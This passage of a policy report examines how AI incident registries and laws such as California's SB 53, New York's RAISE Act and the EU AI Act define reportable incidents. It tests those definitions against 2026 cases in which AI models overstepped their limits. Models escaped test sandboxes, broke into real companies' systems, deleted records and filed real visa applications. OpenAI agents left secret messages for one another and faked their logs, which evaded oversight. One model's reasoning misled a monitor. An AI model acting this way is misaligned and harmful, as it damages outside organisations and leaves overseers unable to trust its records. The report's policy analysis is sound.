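|---|---|---|
| Did an agent act, or did a person act on its output? | A clear answer for 374 of the registry's 487 records | A new category |
| Was there an attacker? | Usually enough to decide | A new category |
| Did the interaction between agents cause the failure? | Occasionally enough | A new category, and logs of their messages |
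| Could a person have stopped the agent in time? | Sometimes enough | A new category, and more detailed reports |
| Did a safeguard work? | Nothing for 80% of the registry's records | New data from the company |
| Which tools could the agent use? | Not enough for any registry record | New data from the company |
| How often do similar agents run without causing harm? | Nothing | Figures on use from developers |

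For the first two questions, maintainers could add a field and relabel old incidents within months. The missing-data view is right about the last three questions, because most incidents would be labeled "unknown" even with perfect categories. For the questions in between, a new category would help somewhat now and more as reports improved.

Categories can also affect what data developers record. If developers know that a report must list every tool an agent used, they have a reason to log tool use before anything goes wrong. The registry's curators couldn't create this incentive because they worked from reports that others had already published.

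Pustozerova and colleagues tried to specify what such logs should contain for security incidents. Two lead authors combined contributions from 23 co-authors, all experts in universities and industry, into a list of 17 items. These include the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, the identity it used, and the chain of people or agents that passed the task to it.

For autonomy, tools and the arrangement of multiple agents, the list separates what the design allowed from what happened. An agent might have permission to delete files without asking but normally ask anyway. If it deletes a folder, an investigator needs to know both what it was permitted to do and whether it asked that time. CSETv1 has a single autonomy field, which can't record both.

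The list reflects expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether it is sufficient or practical. The experts leave open which items should be compulsory. Following the list also creates new risks. Message logs can contain private conversations, and the list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, which a thief could use to get into the same accounts. Attackers might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information, and compromised agents could alter the logs.

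To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains several incidents. Otherwise, a rare combination of labels might identify the company involved. But a rare combination may also be the first sign of a new danger, and free text may be the only record of it, as with the possible early AIDS deaths.

They also suggest matching the level of detail to a report's purpose, so that public reports would contain less than reports used to reproduce an incident or support a court case. A public database could then publish broad categories while the developer or a regulator kept the full account. If the categories changed, someone with access to that account could relabel the old incidents, provided nobody had deleted the logs.

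## Legal definitions of a reportable AI incident

A legal definition is harder to revise than other incident categories because nobody can change it alone. MITRE split Defense Evasion by publishing a new version when it chose to. To change a definition in a California statute, both houses of the legislature must pass a bill, which the governor can veto and opponents can lobby against at every stage. Relabelling old events also can't make up for a late revision, because researchers can apply the new definition to events they know about, but companies generally have no duty to report events that the law didn't cover when they happened.

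The laws on AI incidents are too new for users' dependence on them to have delayed much revision. California's took effect only in January 2026. That summer, AI models broke into real companies' systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require a report, mainly because of what legislators had chosen to leave out.

### What the definitions cover

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and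 15 days to report other serious incidents.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Until then the duty may have little to apply to, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter of the Act as those requirements.

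Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. It puts serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, in a separate category with a five-day reporting deadline.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

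1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

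A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

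New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors might find incidents that a company failed to report.

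The OECD's definition is broader but not binding. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm doesn't have to be serious. The OECD also uses this definition in its common reporting framework, which it offers to governments and companies as a shared benchmark.

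| Definition | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Four kinds of mostly serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | Left out | EU legislators |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only deception | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California's | 72 hours | Only deception | State legislature |
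| OECD | Harm, whether or not serious | None | Separate category, "hazards" | The OECD |

### Who can update the wording?

After the summer's incidents, a spokesperson for California's governor told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law provides for a yearly review of three of its definitions, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. In the review, which starts by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue). These terms determine which models and companies the law covers.

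An earlier draft of the bill, from July 2025, would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations. The July draft would not have let the attorney general change what counted as an incident.

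California has one indirect way to change what companies report. The governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. If that standard were broader, California could learn about more incidents without passing a new bill. This would apply only to developers that chose the federal standard, and only if they or federal officials shared the information with the state.

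Such a standard may be on its way. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force told AI developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, then put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

The European Commission can amend some parts of the EU AI Act by itself, such as the list of high-risk uses, but not the definition of a serious incident. It published draft guidance on that definition in September 2025. Guidance can explain what "serious" means, but it can't add near misses to a definition that requires harm. Changing the definition would take new legislation. EU legislators can act fairly quickly when there is enough political support, as when they postponed the high-risk requirements within about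 two years of the Act's entry into force.

Leaving the definition to an agency doesn't guarantee a faster result. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years later.

### The break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth in September.

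In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment let the model reach the real internet.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
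| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September after studying three of the four incidents in depth. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to conceal evidence or evade oversight. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

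### Applying California's definition

The incidents probably fall outside all four of California's categories.

| Kind of incident | Did it occur? |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights causing death or injury | No. Anthropic reported neither a theft of weights nor any injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The models carried out cyberattacks, but the known damage was far below the threshold |
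| Loss of control causing death or injury | No. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries |
| Deception of the developer | Probably not, but this is the least certain |

The second category covers this kind of behaviour, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but only if it causes enormous harm. Even if the malicious software had cost the owner of each of the 15 affected systems $10 million, the total of $150 million would be less than a sixth of what the law requires.

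For the third category, it is unclear whether the incidents involved a loss of control, which the law doesn't define. The models were attempting the task they had been given, but on systems nobody had authorised them to attack. Whether this was a loss of control matters only if it caused a death or injury.

The fourth category depends on what counts as deception. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. When the company later ran one of its monitoring tools on the record of the incident, the model's reasoning led the tool to conclude that the attack was simulated. But a model can mislead a monitor unintentionally, for example if its own reasoning is biased. The law also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

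An incident that occurs during a test can still be reportable under California's AI law. The law's only exclusion for tests is in the fourth category, and it covers only tests designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models' hacking skills, so if a model had deceived its developer during one of these tests, the exclusion probably would not have applied.

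State officials reached the same overall conclusion. In CalMatters' transcript of an August 10 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services agreed that the OpenAI incident had not met the law's threshold. He also said that the state's knowledge of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from voluntary disclosure.

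The case for reporting OpenAI's incident is stronger than the case for reporting Anthropic's incidents. According to Mission Local, METR reported in late August, after the hearing, that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring than anything Anthropic described, though it is debatable whether it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

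It is also uncertain whom the law covers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether any company was complying. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

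### Applying the other definitions

New York's law would give the same answers as California's, and it had not yet taken effect.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act had also not taken effect when the incidents happened, and the models were probably not high-risk systems. If the definition had applied, the attack by Opus 4.7 would have been the hardest to classify. Taking user data could breach EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, if the data were personal and EU law covered the company. The deleted records could count as serious harm to property, depending on their value and whether the company had copies. None of the four incidents involved a reported injury or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

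The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fits better because it names cyberattacks. The main uncertainty is whether its reporting duty covered unreleased models that their developer was still testing.

Opus 4.7's deletion of records would probably count as an incident under the OECD's definition, since any harm to property is enough. The break-in by the research model, which stopped by itself, could be an incident or only a hazard, depending on whether unauthorised access is itself a harm. Both events would be easiest to classify under the AI Incident Database's definition, which includes near misses.

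The facts needed for these judgments also emerged slowly. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, but did not mention deleted records, which appear in the September assessment. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. California's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so even a much broader definition would not have required a report on the fourth incident for about seven months.

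### Outdated or narrow by choice?

A legal definition can miss an important event because of revision lag, meaning that technology has changed since the definition was written, or because its drafters chose to leave such events out. The drafting history of California's definition shows that its omissions are mostly deliberate.

| Part of the definition | July 2025 draft | Law signed in September 2025 |
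|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable even without harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |

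The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September analysis that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One change it lists limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". But legislators also broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic from 100 to 50.

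The July draft might have covered some of the summer's incidents. Opus 4.7's deletion of records could have counted as property damage, though someone would still have had to decide whether the developer had lost control of the model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the faked logs, because the draft did not require evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

Legislators had a fairly up-to-date threat model in 2025. They wrote about models that carry out cyberattacks without supervision, escape control and deceive their developers, and within a year models had done at least the first. The Anthropic incidents were excluded because of the amount and type of harm the definition required. The state had never collected these reports before, so no archive of past reports or established reporting procedure prevented a broader definition.

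SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time in its section on whistleblowers, and this definition is left over from the broader draft. Under it, theft of a model's weights counts if it damages property. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects. An employee could therefore be responsible for assessing the risk of an incident that the company would not have to report.

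The EU's definition has a different weakness, in that it seems to have become outdated. Article 73 covers high-risk systems and is based on the assumption that the main danger comes from AI products in use. By 2026, however, models were harming outsiders before their developers released them. California anticipated this better, and requires its reporting form to include a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

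California may now revise its definition. Snow said his office was evaluating the thresholds. Later in August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a new AI safety bill, AB 1, on December 7 (Bauer-Kahan, 2026, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*).

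If legislators passed a broader definition in 2027, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, about a year and a half after OpenAI's disclosure. Most of that delay would come from the legislative calendar. Existing users would have little reason to object on compatibility grounds, because California could add a fifth kind of incident and count the first four as before. Companies might still object to the extra reporting.

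### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, wants reporting laws to have clearly limited definitions. It argues that near misses and other warning signs can be relevant to safety but are generally better shared and analysed through voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. Its concern about broad definitions is still reasonable, because developers run huge numbers of tests and an agency that received a report on every anomaly could overlook the serious ones.

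In 2026, voluntary disclosure produced far more detail than the law would have. SB 53 requires only four items on the state's reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Bauer-Kahan acknowledged at the hearing that the companies' own disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would have received under SB 53.

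Companies can decide what to disclose and when. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI also limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to 18 days of activity, although it had detected unusual behaviour in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A legal duty to report incidents would have made it riskier for the company not to disclose them, though it would not automatically have given the investigators more access.

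Some events are informative even though they do almost no harm. Hoefer describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy didn't load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. No law described here would clearly have required a report, yet the model failed in the same basic way as in the break-ins, by continuing its task on a real system.

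Some proposed triggers for incident reporting don't depend on the amount of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that no definition was generally accepted by July 2025. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes immediately escalating a few types of event, including theft of model weights and loss of developer control, before anyone has confirmed harm. It also proposes recording near misses that reveal risks relevant to other developers.

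A list of events like this seems better suited to early warning than a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would still need careful wording, because "loss of developer control" might include every misconfigured test or only cases in which a model resists being stopped. Legislators could limit the extra work by requiring a brief notice for a near miss and a full report only for actual harm.

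The choice will also affect the statistics. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If companies report only what the law requires, the first summary could contain few incidents or none, despite the break-ins of 2026. A legislator who saw no incidents listed might conclude that nothing serious had happened. The office could reduce this risk by listing voluntary reports separately and explaining which kinds of events fall outside the definition.

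### One definition or several?

Because California and New York share a definition, developers have only one to learn and the states can compare and pool their reports, but both states also miss the same events. An AI model that deletes a company's records without injuring anyone falls outside the definition unless the damage is catastrophic or the model deceives its developer. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader in one respect. It counted certain events that did no harm, such as a critical failure of a developer's controls, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A test environment with accidental internet access might have qualified. New York dropped that wording when it adopted California's.

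When states copy one another's legal definitions, a new kind of incident can be more likely to go uncovered. Suppose each of three laws has an even chance of covering it. If legislators drafted the laws independently, the chance that at least one covered the incident would be 7 in 8 (1 − ½ × ½ × ½). If two were copies of the first, the chance would be 1 in 2. The real difference is probably smaller, because legislators in different states consult many of the same experts and companies.

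California's choices could also spread. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that early decisions about implementing it will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report defends the law as a way to gather evidence for better policies, but warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective ones. A narrow reporting duty weakens that defence, because the state may not collect the evidence that would show the definition needs changing.

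States could share a core definition and still add their own categories. If New York restored its category for failed controls, developers would have one more kind of event to report there, but both states could still compare incidents under the shared categories. Developers already can't use identical procedures in the two states, because New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days.

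Copying also makes later revisions harder to coordinate. If California broadened its definition, New York would have to pass its own bill to match it, and companies would have to work with two definitions until it did. Any other state that had copied the original would also have to pass a bill.
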